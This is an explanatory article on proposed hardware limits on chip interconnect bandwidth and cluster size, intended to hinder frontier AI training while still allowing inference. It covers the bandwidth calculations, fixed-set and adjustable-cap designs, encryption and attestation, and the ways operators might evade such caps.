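# Fixed hardware limits on interconnect bandwidth and cluster size in AI chips

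## What a limit on chip links is and what it is for

The largest AI models are trained on clusters of tens of thousands of specialized chips that constantly exchange data. A limit on chip links restricts that exchange. It may cap how fast every chip sends and receives data, or it may allow each chip fast links to a few neighbors and only slow links to everything else. In both cases the chips calculate as fast as before. Proponents want hardware that runs finished models and small jobs well but is poorly suited to training frontier models, the most capable of their time.

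The idea entered policy in October 2022, when the United States made link speed one of the criteria for deciding which AI chips need an export license. In January 2024 a working paper from RAND, an American research institute, proposed chips that would exchange data quickly only with a fixed set of other chips.

### How data moves in an AI data center

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialized for neural network arithmetic. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) or close relatives. Fast arithmetic is of little use unless data arrives in time, and the links that carry the data get much slower with distance. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs now in full production, shows the size of this slowdown.

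Data travels the shortest distance between a processor and its memory. Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes (GB) of memory stacked beside it and can move data to and from that memory at 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s). The GPU consists of two pieces of silicon, called dies, each about as large as chipmaking equipment can print. A die-to-die link inside the package makes the two work as one GPU. NVIDIA's description of the architecture names this link but doesn't give its speed.

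Beyond the package lies the scale-up network, here NVLink, which runs through switches in the rack and lets each of the 72 GPUs reach any other. It gives each GPU 3 TB/s, counting both directions. Data bound for another rack takes the scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, and there each GPU has 0.45 TB/s, again counting both directions. Each step outward, from memory to NVLink and from NVLink to the wider network, costs a factor of between six and seven. (In July 2026 the company was still announcing peaks of 22 TB/s for memory and 3.6 TB/s for NVLink.)

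The connection to the outside world has even less bandwidth. For a whole cluster of the previous GPU generation, NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* recommends at least two Ethernet links of 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s) to the customer's own network. At eight bits to a byte, two such links carry 25 GB/s in each direction. A single Rubin GPU has nine times that bandwidth to other racks.

Slowing one of these levels without slowing another is easier if they use separate equipment, as they often do. Cisco (2026) describes a previous-generation rack in which every tray of processors has four network cards for traffic to other servers and a separate card for traffic with the outside. A cluster can extend beyond one building, though. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the company is joining AI data centers at different sites over dedicated fiber.

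### Training and inference

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024 and used in many calculations on this subject, has 405 billion parameters. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary.

Inference is the use of a trained model, whose parameters no longer change. In the first phase, prefill, the tokens of the user's prompt pass through the model's layers together, and each layer multiplies its input by its own parameters. In the second phase, decoding, the model produces its answer one token at a time. For each new token, it runs through the layers again and reads the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the text so far. During decoding, the chip reads many parameters from memory but does little arithmetic with each, which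 is why NVIDIA describes this phase as bound by the memory system.

Only text has to enter or leave a cluster that is serving a model. nacicankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a cluster of 256 GPUs serving a large model puts out about 385,000 tokens per second. At 250 bytes per token, nearly all of it overhead, the traffic to users is about 0.77 Gb/s, a small fraction of what a single GPU can send to its neighbor.

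Training sets the values of a model's parameters. The model receives a batch of text and predicts each next token, and a score measures how far off the predictions were. A second calculation runs backward through the layers to find the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the error. This list of corrections is called the gradient. It has one entry per parameter, so it is about as large as the model. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 810 GB at two bytes per entry. The training program applies the corrections and fetches the next batch. A run of that size repeats this cycle roughly a million times.

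This long first stage is called pre-training. Developers then fine-tune the model by running the same cycle on far fewer examples. They also train it with reinforcement learning, which alternates the cycle with long stretches of inference, where the model generates answers and a program or a second model scores them.

### How a job spreads over many chips

No single chip can hold a frontier model, let alone train one in reasonable time, so developers divide the work among many chips. They can divide it in four main ways and usually combine several.

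In data parallelism, each worker, which may be one chip or a large group of chips, holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. This gives the workers different gradients, which they must average before changing any parameters, or the copies would no longer match. They combine the gradients with an all-reduce, which adds the workers' lists entry by entry and gives every worker the result. If one worker holds (2, 4) and another holds (4, 0), both finish with (6, 4), and dividing by two gives the average, (3, 2).

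The plainest all-reduce uses a central server. Each worker sends in its gradient and gets the average back, so its link carries the gradient once in each direction. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, take this as their baseline for what data parallelism requires. The server itself has to handle everyone's traffic at once, however, and in practice developers prefer other schemes, such as the ring. In a ring, *N* workers form a circle and cut the gradient into *N* pieces. At every step each worker passes one piece to its neighbor, which adds its own values to it. After *N* − 1 steps each worker holds one piece that contains everybody's contribution, and another *N* − 1 steps carry the finished pieces around to all. Each worker has by then sent

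2 × (*N* − 1) / *N* × the size of the gradient,

which is 1.75 times the gradient for eight workers and never quite twice, however many join. The load on each worker's link therefore depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on the size of the cluster. Some hardware also shortens the work: NVIDIA's NVLink switches contain circuits that do the adding on the way.

Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside each layer across chips. Each chip holds a slice of the layer's parameters and computes a partial result. The chips must combine these results, usually through two all-reduces per layer, before the calculation can continue. The chips exchange activations, the intermediate values for the tokens being processed. Each exchange is far smaller than a gradient, but there are many of them, and the chips sit idle until each one finishes. Developers therefore prefer to keep tensor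 parallelism inside the scale-up network.

Pipeline parallelism assigns whole layers to different chips. A chip with the first ten layers sends its output only to the chip with the next ten. For each token, that output is one list of activations, which is 16,384 numbers long in Llama 3.1 405B. In training, the matching corrections come back the other way. This is usually the way to divide a single copy of a model that puts the least load on the links between chips, but Scher and Thiergart point out that the activations for a token still take up much more room than the token's number in the vocabulary.

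Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts. Each token uses only a few of them. If the experts sit on different chips, every chip must send its tokens to the chips that hold the right experts and then collect the results, in every such layer. Engineers call this pattern all-to-all because any chip may have to exchange data with any other. NVIDIA advertises the fast links in its newest rack for this traffic, in both training and inference. The technical blogger chuanli11 (2026) writes in *Vera Rubin NVL72* that the rack's faster memory helps decoding, and its faster NVLink helps all-reduce, expert traffic and the division of a model across chips.

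Inference can also depend heavily on fast links when one copy of a model is spread over several chips. But separate copies of a finished model have no gradients to reconcile, so they can answer different users for months without exchanging anything. In ordinary training, two copies must reconcile hundreds of gigabytes every few seconds.

Large training runs follow the same division. For most of the pre-training of Llama 3.1 405B, each copy of the model occupied 128 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Meta split each copy into sixteen pipeline stages, split each stage across eight GPUs with tensor parallelism, and used data parallelism between copies.

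### Two ways to place the limit

A per-chip cap lowers the total link speed of every chip. If eight chips can each normally exchange data at a speed of 100, the cap might reduce that to 25. Any chip can still reach any other, and the eight can join thousands more under the same cap, but no two of them have a fast connection. A boundary cap limits the speed between groups of chips. If chips 1 to 4 form one pod and chips 5 to 8 another, data still moves at 100 inside each pod, but all data between the pods has to go through a single connection with a speed of 1.

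Suppose the owner runs a finished model that needs the memory of four chips. The model fits in one pod, so it runs at full speed under a boundary cap. Under a per-chip cap, the four chips exchange data in every layer at only a quarter of their usual bandwidth, and users may notice the delay. If the owner instead trains a model across all eight chips, exchanging gradients takes about four times as long under the per-chip cap. The boundary cap slows this job far more, because the two pods have to synchronize their copies of the model through the narrow connection between them. A model small enough for a single chip runs equally well under either cap.

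Results for one arrangement are therefore weak evidence about the other. Even if a chip with halved links trains large models well, the same chip might not do so behind a boundary that lets through a hundredth of the normal traffic or less.

A cap also has to cover every route out of a chip. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that data could leave through the PCIe connection, the standard link to the server's main processor, and reach other accelerators from there. They expect this detour to reduce performance, but the connection is still fast, carrying up to 256 GB/s on a Rubin GPU.

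O'Gara and colleagues distinguish two designs for limiting clusters. In a fixed set, the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod and authorizes each of them to connect at high speed only with the others in it; links to anything outside are very slow. An adjustable cap has no preset membership. Each chip checks the identity of the chips it connects to and keeps their number, or the bandwidth between them, under a ceiling that a regulator or another authorized party can later raise or lower. A ceiling on numbers produces something close to a pod, while a ceiling on bandwidth can resemble a per-chip cap, so readers can't tell from the word "adjustable" which kind of limit a proposal contains.

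Scher and Thiergart instead put the limit in the network equipment around a pod, which makes it a boundary cap that inspectors could add to chips already in use.

### What the limits are for

All of these proposals rely on training needing far more chips than inference. Frontier developers typically train on very large numbers of advanced chips, more than 100,000 H100s in O'Gara and colleagues' example. Inference needs only roughly enough chips to hold the model in memory. Scher and Thiergart put that at around ten for some of the best models of 2024, although they think pods of perhaps 128 would be considerably more efficient. Their example of a boundary cap therefore gives 128 chips fast links to each other and an outside connection with enough bandwidth for tokens but far too little for gradients. The cap is meant to make a large training run so slow, for instance a hundred times slower,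 that nobody would attempt it, though they don't claim it would make one impossible.

How wide that gap is depends on the models in use at the time. Nvidia now sells racks of 72 tightly linked GPUs for inference as well as training because large models benefit from them. A pod that suited the models of 2024 may be too small for later ones, and enlarging it would also make it better for training. Very small pods would restrict inference too. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, too little for Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per parameter, so an operator whose chips came in isolated groups of four could not serve that model efficiently at that precision. Scher and Thiergart mention restricting inference as a possible aim in its own right for an agreement that covers running large models.

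The limits have two main uses. One is to allow chip sales to buyers whom the seller's government does not trust with frontier training. The buyer gets hardware for running models, and the manufacturer keeps a customer. O'Gara and colleagues make a broader version of this argument for hardware controls in general. They argue that a government would have less reason to keep chips out of a country if it could be confident about what the chips were doing, but that this confidence might have to be extremely high before any government relaxed its export rules. After the sale, the buyer may want to remove the limit and can work on it for years without inspection. For this use, the limit therefore has to be built into the hardware and be very hard to undo.

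The other use is to show treaty partners that no large training run is under way. If two governments agree to keep all training below a certain amount of computation, each needs a way to check on the other without seeing its code, data or model parameters. The wiring of a data center reveals none of these. Scher and Thiergart propose networking equipment with a physical switch between a fast and a very slow setting. Inspectors and security cameras would confirm that the switch stayed on slow, except for short periods, perhaps once every 48 hours, when an operator needs to load a new model. They also suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case someone hides a transmitter inside.

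The scheme covers only chips whose location the inspectors know, so it needs a reliable count of them. It is also easy to reverse, because a government that left the treaty could return its pods to full speed by changing the network equipment. Scher and Thiergart regard this as convenient for signatories but a weakness in any agreement meant to last for decades.

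## Calculations of how much data training and inference must move

The amount of data that must cross a slow link, and how often, determines whether the link stops a training run or only delays it. When each pod holds a full copy of the model, one gradient must cross between pods at every step. A per-chip bandwidth cap also slows the much more frequent traffic within each copy, so its effect needs a separate calculation.

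### Gradients and text at the edge of a pod

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, work out the boundary case for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per entry, its gradient takes up

671 billion × 2 bytes = 1.342 TB,

and every pod has to send and receive that amount at each step. All the experts count, because a large batch sends some tokens to practically every one. Sarbakysh and Moskvin take ten seconds as a reasonable order of magnitude for a step. The link then has to carry 134 GB/s in each direction on average, or about 10¹¹ bytes per second.

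Distance alone does not rule out splitting a training run across sites. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

When the same pod runs a finished model, only text has to cross its edge. If it has 72 chips and each processes 10,000 tokens per second, the traffic at two bytes per token is

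72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.44 MB per second,

roughly a ninety-thousandth of the gradient traffic in one direction. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a hard limit of 1 MB/s, a figure they chose after tests on a small cluster. At that speed one gradient exchange takes 1.34 million seconds, or fifteen and a half days. Without the cap, the whole step takes ten seconds.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that no all-reduce among the workers can move less data than the ring. Among *N* workers, at least *N* − 1 messages must pass before any worker can hold the complete sum, and then each of the other *N* − 1 workers must receive one more message. Two pods therefore need fifteen days, and a large number of pods about a month, unless a central server or the network does the adding.

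The training side of this calculation is robust. A longer step lowers the average traffic but does not shorten the exchange. A more compact number format does shorten it, to just under eight days at one byte per entry and 23 hours at one bit. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts the largest model that can synchronize within ten minutes over a 60 Mb/s upload link at 600 million parameters, with 32-bit gradients. At 1 MB/s, the limit would be 80 million.

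An operator could also keep the chips busy during the exchange by processing a much larger batch. For each step's computation to last fifteen days instead of ten seconds, the batch would have to grow 134,000-fold. Meta used 16 million tokens per step for Llama 3.1 405B, so the larger batch would contain about 2 trillion tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives 13 trillion tokens for a model of this size, so the entire run would consist of about six updates.

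Six enormous updates cannot replace a million ordinary ones. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the right correction, but beyond a certain size the estimate is already good enough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph adopt an approximation from earlier research in which a step with batch size *b* achieves

maximum progress / (1 + *b*₀ / *b*),

where *b*₀ is the critical batch size. At *b* = *b*₀ a step already makes half the progress that an infinitely large batch would allow, so no batch can ever do more than twice as well.

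The inference calculation is less certain. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, measured 11,532 tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek-R1 on one Nvidia rack and 12,534 on its successor, with each user receiving 93 tokens per second. When each user received 231, throughput fell to about 1,000 per chip. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* reports 14,659 for a setup that served users slowly, counting input and output together. A rate of 10,000 tokens per second per chip is therefore realistic, but 72 chips at that rate exceed a cap of 1 MB/s unless the cap applies to each direction separately and prompts are about as long as answers.

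Two bytes per token is also optimistic. Two bytes can distinguish 65,536 tokens, but Llama's vocabulary has 128,000, so the text needs light compression to fit. More importantly, the figure leaves out packaging and addressing. At nacicankaya's 250 bytes per token, the same 72 chips would need 180 MB/s, and the ratio of training bandwidth to inference bandwidth would shrink from ninety thousand to about 750. An operator under a 1 MB/s cap would have to remove that overhead at the boundary. Images and video need even more bandwidth, which hardware tests have confirmed for images.

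Inference will need more bandwidth as chips get faster. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that Nvidia's newest rack delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the earlier GB200 rack when running DeepSeek-R1. A pod that switched to the newer chips at the same power could go from producing 1.4 MB/s of text to nearly 8 MB/s. A regulator that set a cap in bytes per second would have to raise it periodically or let it become a limit on inference.

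### Loading the model

A pod must load the model's parameters before it can serve users. In the same two-byte format, the parameters are the same size as the gradient, so loading DeepSeek-R1 through a 1 MB/s link also takes fifteen and a half days. The four-bit version in SemiAnalysis's tests would take almost four days. No operator could work with delays this long, so any boundary cap this tight needs a separate rule for loading parameters.

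Scher and Thiergart propose a switch that would restore full speed perhaps once every 48 hours. This solves the operator's problem, but a violator could also use it to try to train one model across two pods. At 400 Gb/s, their example of a normal connection, the parameters arrive in 27 seconds, and two pods can exchange gradients in the same time. Each pod could then train alone for about 17,000 ten-second steps until the next full-speed window. Only training experiments can show whether copies that drift apart for that long still combine into a good model, but the limit itself clearly should include the length and frequency of these windows.

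Sarbakysh and Moskvin list other remedies. The rule could limit total traffic over a longer period, allow rare bursts, or route the parameters through a server that the inspectors trust, which would check them before passing them on. They also note that loading requires only incoming traffic, which suggests a stricter version of the switch that opens only the incoming lane. The model would still load in seconds, but sending a gradient out of the pod would take fifteen days, as before.

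### The threshold that Scher and Thiergart suggest

Scher and Thiergart derive a lower cap from an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, using the 128 H100s that held each copy during training. Sending a gradient of about 810 GB every 6.2 seconds requires 131 GB/s in each direction. For inference, they take Meta's figure of 5,000 prompt tokens per second on 16 GPUs, scale it up to 128, and allow 17 bits per token, which gives 85 KB/s. Writing answers is slower and needs only 17 KB/s. Training thus moves 1.5 million times as much data per second as processing prompts.

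They then allow for a violator who uses low-communication training, which removes most of this margin. They assume the violator could exchange gradients a hundredth as often and make each exchange a hundred times smaller. Training would then need to move 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. They set the cap at about a hundredth of this, 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) in each direction, which is still somewhat more than inference needs in their example. At that cap, each exchange takes 18 hours instead of about ten minutes. Their target of slowing training about a hundredfold therefore already accounts for low-communication training.

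The same allowance shows how much looser the newer proposal is:

| | Scher and Thiergart | Sarbakysh and Moskvin |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1, 671B |
| Chips per pod | 128 | 72 |
| Gradient traffic, each direction | 131 GB/s | 134 GB/s |
| Text traffic | 85 KB/s | 1.44 MB/s |
| Suggested cap | 125 KB/s | 1 MB/s |
| Time to load the model at the cap | 75 days | 15.5 days |
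| Slowdown if a violator cuts gradient traffic 10,000-fold | about 105 times | about 13 times |

The lower cap would be hard to keep today. If each chip in a 128-chip pod handled 10,000 tokens per second, as chips in newer racks do with DeepSeek-R1, transmitting the pod's text would take 2.7 MB/s at 17 bits per token. Scher and Thiergart expect that compression could bring a token below one bit, but even at one bit the pod would need 160 KB/s. They call their numbers illustrative and propose making the pods smaller to handle higher throughput.

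A violator could also send activations between pods, using pipeline parallelism to split a single, very deep model across 128 pods. This narrows the margin, because the activations for one token of Llama take up about 15,000 times as much space as the token itself, compared with the factor of 1.5 million for gradients. Scher and Thiergart consider a model that sends unusually few activations per token, 5,000 numbers of two bytes each. A 125 KB/s link could carry the activations for 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression and other savings improved that a hundredfold, training would run at 1,250 tokens per second, about 2,000 times slower than Llama's. They warn that the number of activations sent per token grows more slowly than model size, and that sparser designs might reduce it further.

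A cap on bandwidth between pods can also slow a training run only so much, because a pod with enough memory for the whole job can process every share of the batch in turn without exchanging gradients with other pods. Llama's training ran 128 copies of the model at once and took about a million steps of 6.2 seconds each, or 72 days. One pod would need 128 times as long, about 25 years. For a run of that size, the most a cap can slow training is therefore about a hundredfold, and this maximum falls as the pod gets larger or its chips get faster.

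### A cap on every chip

A per-chip cap calls for a different starting point, the share of each step in which a chip waits for data. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, call this exposed communication. The rest overlaps with computing and costs no extra time. If exposed communication takes up a share *f* of the step and the cap lowers bandwidth from *B* to *B′*, the new step time equals the old one multiplied by

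1 − *f* + *f* × (*B* / *B′*).

If *f* is 0.1 and the cap cuts link bandwidth from 900 to 400 GB/s (both directions combined), each step takes 0.9 + 0.1 × 2.25 = 1.125 times as long. An 80-day run would then take 90 days.

An *f* of 0.1 can be compared with measurements in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which examined five models that a company was training on 384 to 1,664 GPUs. At its peak, communication took between 20% and 55% of a step, depending on the model. If all of it was exposed and ran over the capped links, the same cut would lengthen steps by 25% to 69%.

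Lower values are plausible too. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) recorded real workloads and replayed them in a simulator with twice the bandwidth between servers. The most communication-heavy training run became 28.7% faster per step, which corresponds to an *f* of 0.57. The two largest runs, on 128 and 256 GPUs, gained 3.9% and 3.4% because computing took up most of the time. That implies an *f* of about 0.07 to 0.08, so the example is in the right range for a run with a lot of computing per chip.

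The share also changes with the size of the cluster. When Fernandez and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a fixed amount of work per GPU, exposed communication was unavoidable above 128 GPUs. Each GPU processed 37% less text per second at 2,048 GPUs than at 128. Part of that loss came from latency, the delay before data starts to arrive. A bandwidth cap does not lengthen latency, so the formula overestimates how much a cap would slow such runs.

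The simple formula understates the slowdown when slower links expose communication that was hidden behind computing. Suppose a ten-second step has nine seconds of computing and one second of exposed communication, with another six seconds of communication hidden behind the computing. The bandwidth cut makes communication take 2.25 times as long, so the six hidden seconds become 13.5, of which the computing can hide at most nine. The step now takes 9 + 2.25 + 4.5 = 15.75 seconds, an increase of 57.5% instead of 12.5%. If only three seconds had been hidden, they would become 6.75, all of which could stay hidden, and the formula would hold.

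Overlapping more communication with computation does not always improve speed. Ding and colleagues found that one way of dividing a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model overlapped more of its communication but was still slower, because it moved more data in total. Engineers who receive capped chips can look for divisions that move less data, even if less of the communication is overlapped, so they may lose less speed than they would calculate from their old setup.

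### Why one cap can block training and the other only taxes it

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give formulas for the traffic that each way of dividing the work creates. They simplify a language model to a stack of large matrix multiplications, which account for most of its arithmetic. Below, *N* is the number of parameters, *b* the number of tokens in a batch, *L* the number of layers, *d* the length of a token's list of activations, *h* the larger width inside a layer, and *k* the number of parts into which the method divides the work.

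| Method | Numbers moved per step, whole cluster |
|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2 × *N* × (*k* − 1) |
| Tensor parallelism | about 8 × *b* × *L* × √(*d* × *h* × *k*), for large *k* |
| Pipeline parallelism | 2 × *b* × *d* × (*k* − 1) |
| Expert parallelism | 2 × *b* × *d* × (*L* − 1) × (*k* − 1) / *k* |

Gradient traffic is the only kind that does not depend on batch size. In the training runs that Li and colleagues measured, on models of 39 to 145 billion parameters, tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99% of the communication volume. If each copy of the model fits in a pod, only a cap on each chip's bandwidth slows tensor-parallel traffic, and a very tight cap would also severely slow inference that runs on several chips.

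This is why the two caps differ so much in strength. A regulator can cut bandwidth at the edge of a pod from 50 GB/s to 1 MB/s, a factor of 50,000, because text needs so little of it. With *f* at 0.1, the formula for step time then gives a slowdown of about 5,000, so operators would rather train in one pod. Overlapping computing with communication would barely help, since ten seconds of computing hide at most ten seconds of a fifteen-day exchange. *GeoMesh* (2026), a study of training across distant sites, reports the same effect on much faster links, where full 32-bit exchanges would have left the chips idle for 37 to 83 seconds per round even with perfect overlap.

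When a training run is short of bandwidth, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect the useful share of each chip's time to fall with roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so a larger cluster still trains faster. By that estimate, a buyer could make up for a 12.5% slowdown with 17% to 19% more chips. Under a boundary cap, however, adding pods that hold their own copies of the model does not shorten the gradient exchange.

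A per-chip cap might matter more for much larger runs. In a simulation by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, a three-month run on H100 servers joined by InfiniBand can reach about 2 × 10²⁸ floating-point operations (FLOP) before data movement leaves chips substantially idle. That is about 500 times the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B. They also find that near 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, latency alone would make the run take longer than three months, regardless of the number of chips.

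In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified equations, the largest efficient training run grows with the fourth power of the bandwidth between servers when the other terms stay fixed. Cutting that bandwidth to four ninths, the same proportion as a cut from 900 to 400, would lower the limit about 26-fold, to roughly 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still twenty times larger than Llama's run. A cap on the links inside each server would not change the result, because the equations treat a server as one large chip. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that such estimates could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred. If developers can enlarge batches faster than the two assume, the original limit rises to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

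## Design studies of chips locked into a fixed group

A boundary cap limits large training runs only if the group inside the boundary stays small. If the owner of a 72-chip pod could connect another thousand chips to its fast links, the slow outside connection would no longer limit training. Several studies have therefore examined how a chip could identify the other chips in its group. No manufacturer has built such a restriction into its chips, so these studies offer designs and expert opinions but no test results.

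### The fixed set

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, traces the idea to a request for comment from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. The request concerned a limit of less than 1 GB/s on communication outside a pre-authorized pod of chips. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a January 2024 RAND paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues about chips that the government could exempt from the controls, calls such a pod a "Fixed Set". The study by O'Gara and colleagues, which Kulp co-wrote, describes in more detail how the pod would work.

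O'Gara and colleagues propose using a hardware root of trust to keep the buyer from changing the manufacturer's list of members. This is a small block of circuitry whose keys and first instructions nobody can alter after manufacture. When a chip starts, the block checks the firmware, the chip's built-in control software, before letting it run. If an owner installed firmware that ignored the membership list, the chip would not work.

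O'Gara and colleagues do not specify how chips in the set recognize each other. A standard method would give each chip a private key, a secret number that never leaves the chip, and the public keys of all the other members. Chip A sends chip B a random number. B signs the number with its private key, and A checks the signature against B's public key. A chip outside the set cannot produce a valid signature, and replaying an earlier exchange fails because the number is new each time.

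An unknown chip on the pod's outside connection gets only the usual slow link. If it appears on the fast links inside the pod, it counts as tampering, and the member chips should stop working. That is a harsh penalty if a technician has merely plugged in the wrong cable, and O'Gara and colleagues do not discuss who could reverse the shutdown.

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, has since listed this proposal, selling chips in fixed sets, among the mechanisms that could help a chip earn a security certification.

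### The adjustable cap

Under an adjustable cap, chips identify one another by a cryptographic identity instead of a preset list. In O'Gara and colleagues' version, each chip stores a maximum number of partners and periodically checks whether the regulator has changed it. If the regulator lowers the cap from 72 to 8, the chip slows or cuts connections until it complies.

Limiting the number of partners each chip has does not necessarily limit cluster size. In a ring all-reduce, every worker exchanges data with only two neighbors, so ten thousand chips could average their gradients under a cap of two. To limit cluster size, the cap would also have to count the chips reachable through each chip's partners. A fixed set avoids this problem because all its members share one closed list. An adjustable cap requires a view of the whole network, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that individual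 components lack one. Network cards and switches receive information only about directly connected devices, and a server's main processor may have little information beyond its own connections.

The main advantage of an adjustable cap is that a regulator can set different limits for different customers and change them after the sale. But an attacker could raise the cap with a forged order, so chips would accept only orders signed by the regulator. For a related mechanism, licenses that unlock a chip for a limited amount of work, O'Gara and colleagues suggest tying each license to one device and numbering it so that the chip rejects old ones. Orders to change a cap would need the same protection, or an owner could reuse an old order that set a higher cap. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether designers can make such caps remotely adjustable without letting even an attacker with moderate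 resources bypass them easily.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) mentions a stricter variant in which two chips can communicate only with a governor's explicit permission. This could require signatures from several governors, such as three out of five, so that no single government would control it. But 72 chips form 2,556 pairs, and 100,000 chips form about five billion, so in practice the governors would have to approve whole groups.

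### Encrypted links

Controlling the networking equipment in a large data center would be difficult because cables carry any signal and the switches and management software come from several suppliers. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest that high-performance chips encrypt everything they send to one another. Whoever hands out the keys would then decide which chips can work together.

The operator could submit a list of the chips that will share a job to a key authority, which would check the list against the rules and, if it approved, give each chip the public keys of the others. Each chip would then generate a random session key for its outgoing data, encrypt a copy of this key for every approved partner, and send out the copies. The partners could then read the chip's data, while other chips on the network would receive the same signals but be unable to decrypt them.

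Such an authority would also solve the problem of the ring for an adjustable cap, because it sees the complete list of chips and can reject a list of 73 when the limit is 72, as long as it never puts the same chip on two lists at once. A fixed set doesn't need the authority, because the manufacturer can store the members' public keys in the chips.

Encryption controls only whether two chips can exchange data. A boundary cap also needs a slow route for text, and some component must separately limit that route's speed. NVIDIA's NVLink switches can add up gradients in transit, but only if they can read them, so either the switches need keys too or the chips must do the adding.

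Current chips already contain several of the necessary parts. As Ansari notes, NVIDIA's H100 has keys fused into the chip at manufacture, verifies the signature on its firmware at startup, and can produce signed reports about its state. It also has dedicated circuits for encrypting PCIe traffic. It has none for NVLink, but O'Gara and colleagues thought commercial demand might bring them to later chips, since customers who want to protect a model running on several GPUs need encryption between those GPUs. NVIDIA has since announced protection across NVLink for its Vera Rubin rack. This feature keeps others from reading the customer's data, but it still lets the customer choose which GPUs work together, which a fixed set would have to prevent.

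Encryption seems to require only a small share of a chip's computing power. Encrypting and authenticating one byte takes roughly 75 simple operations, so an H100 would need about 7 × 10¹³ operations per second to cover its 900 GB/s of NVLink traffic. That is between 3% and 4% of its peak speed at 8-bit precision, and dedicated circuits could do the work without slowing the rest of the chip. If a future chip lacked such circuits, O'Gara and colleagues would instead use occasional random identity checks, which they expect to be less secure.

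### Broken and compromised members

Chips in large clusters fail regularly, and there is no obvious way to replace them in a fixed set. If 5% of the chips failed each year, a set of 72 would shrink to about 59 in four years. The manufacturer could include spares. This is easier in NVIDIA's racks, where switches connect every GPU to every other, than in Google's TPU clusters, where the chips form a grid and one failure disrupts the routes between others. Spares also make the set larger from the start, unless they stay locked until the operator needs them.

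Alternatively, the manufacturer or a regulator could sign a new list that replaces the broken chip with a working one. O'Gara and colleagues ask whether this can be secure but do not answer the question. The signer would need proof that the old chip had left the set, perhaps obtained by requiring its return. Otherwise, an owner could enlarge the set by reporting false failures. Allowing updates also exposes the set to forged ones, a risk that a permanent list would avoid.

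A regulator in another country may also want to confirm that a set still has its original members. Remote attestation is an established method for checking a single chip. The chip records which firmware it has loaded, signs the record with its private key and sends it to the regulator, who already has the public key. In a set, every chip could also report which partners it accepts, and the regulator could check that all the lists match. O'Gara and colleagues still list the attestation of whole sets as an open problem. Attestation also cannot reveal a physical change that the chip's own tests have missed, even if the signature is valid.

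The greatest weakness of fixed sets is that an attacker may need to compromise only a few members. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between pods that should be separate. Under a per-chip cap, an attacker would have to modify every chip that needed faster links, whereas one successful modification in a fixed set can benefit the whole pod. Each chip in a fixed set therefore needs much stronger protection.

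The strength of protection needed depends on the opponent. Ansari argues that governance hardware should reliably reveal tampering, as International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards are meant to do, but need not withstand every attack. This standard suits a treaty with inspections better than exported chips, whose buyers may face few consequences if tampering is discovered.

### What a single set can train

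If the sets stay isolated, buying more of them lets an owner train more models but not larger ones. The limit for each model follows from the speed of one set and the time available. A rack with 72 GPUs of NVIDIA's GB200 generation has a combined rating of 162 PFLOP/s, or 1.62 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At 40% utilization, it performs

1.62 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 5 × 10²³ operations

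in 90 days. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. At 20 tokens per parameter, the set could therefore train a model with 65 billion parameters on 1.3 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B took about 80 times as much computation.

Longer training runs help only up to a point. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that of GPT-5 as 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the latter an estimate by Epoch AI. The same rack would take about 19 months to match DeepSeek-V3's total and 32 years to match GPT-5's.

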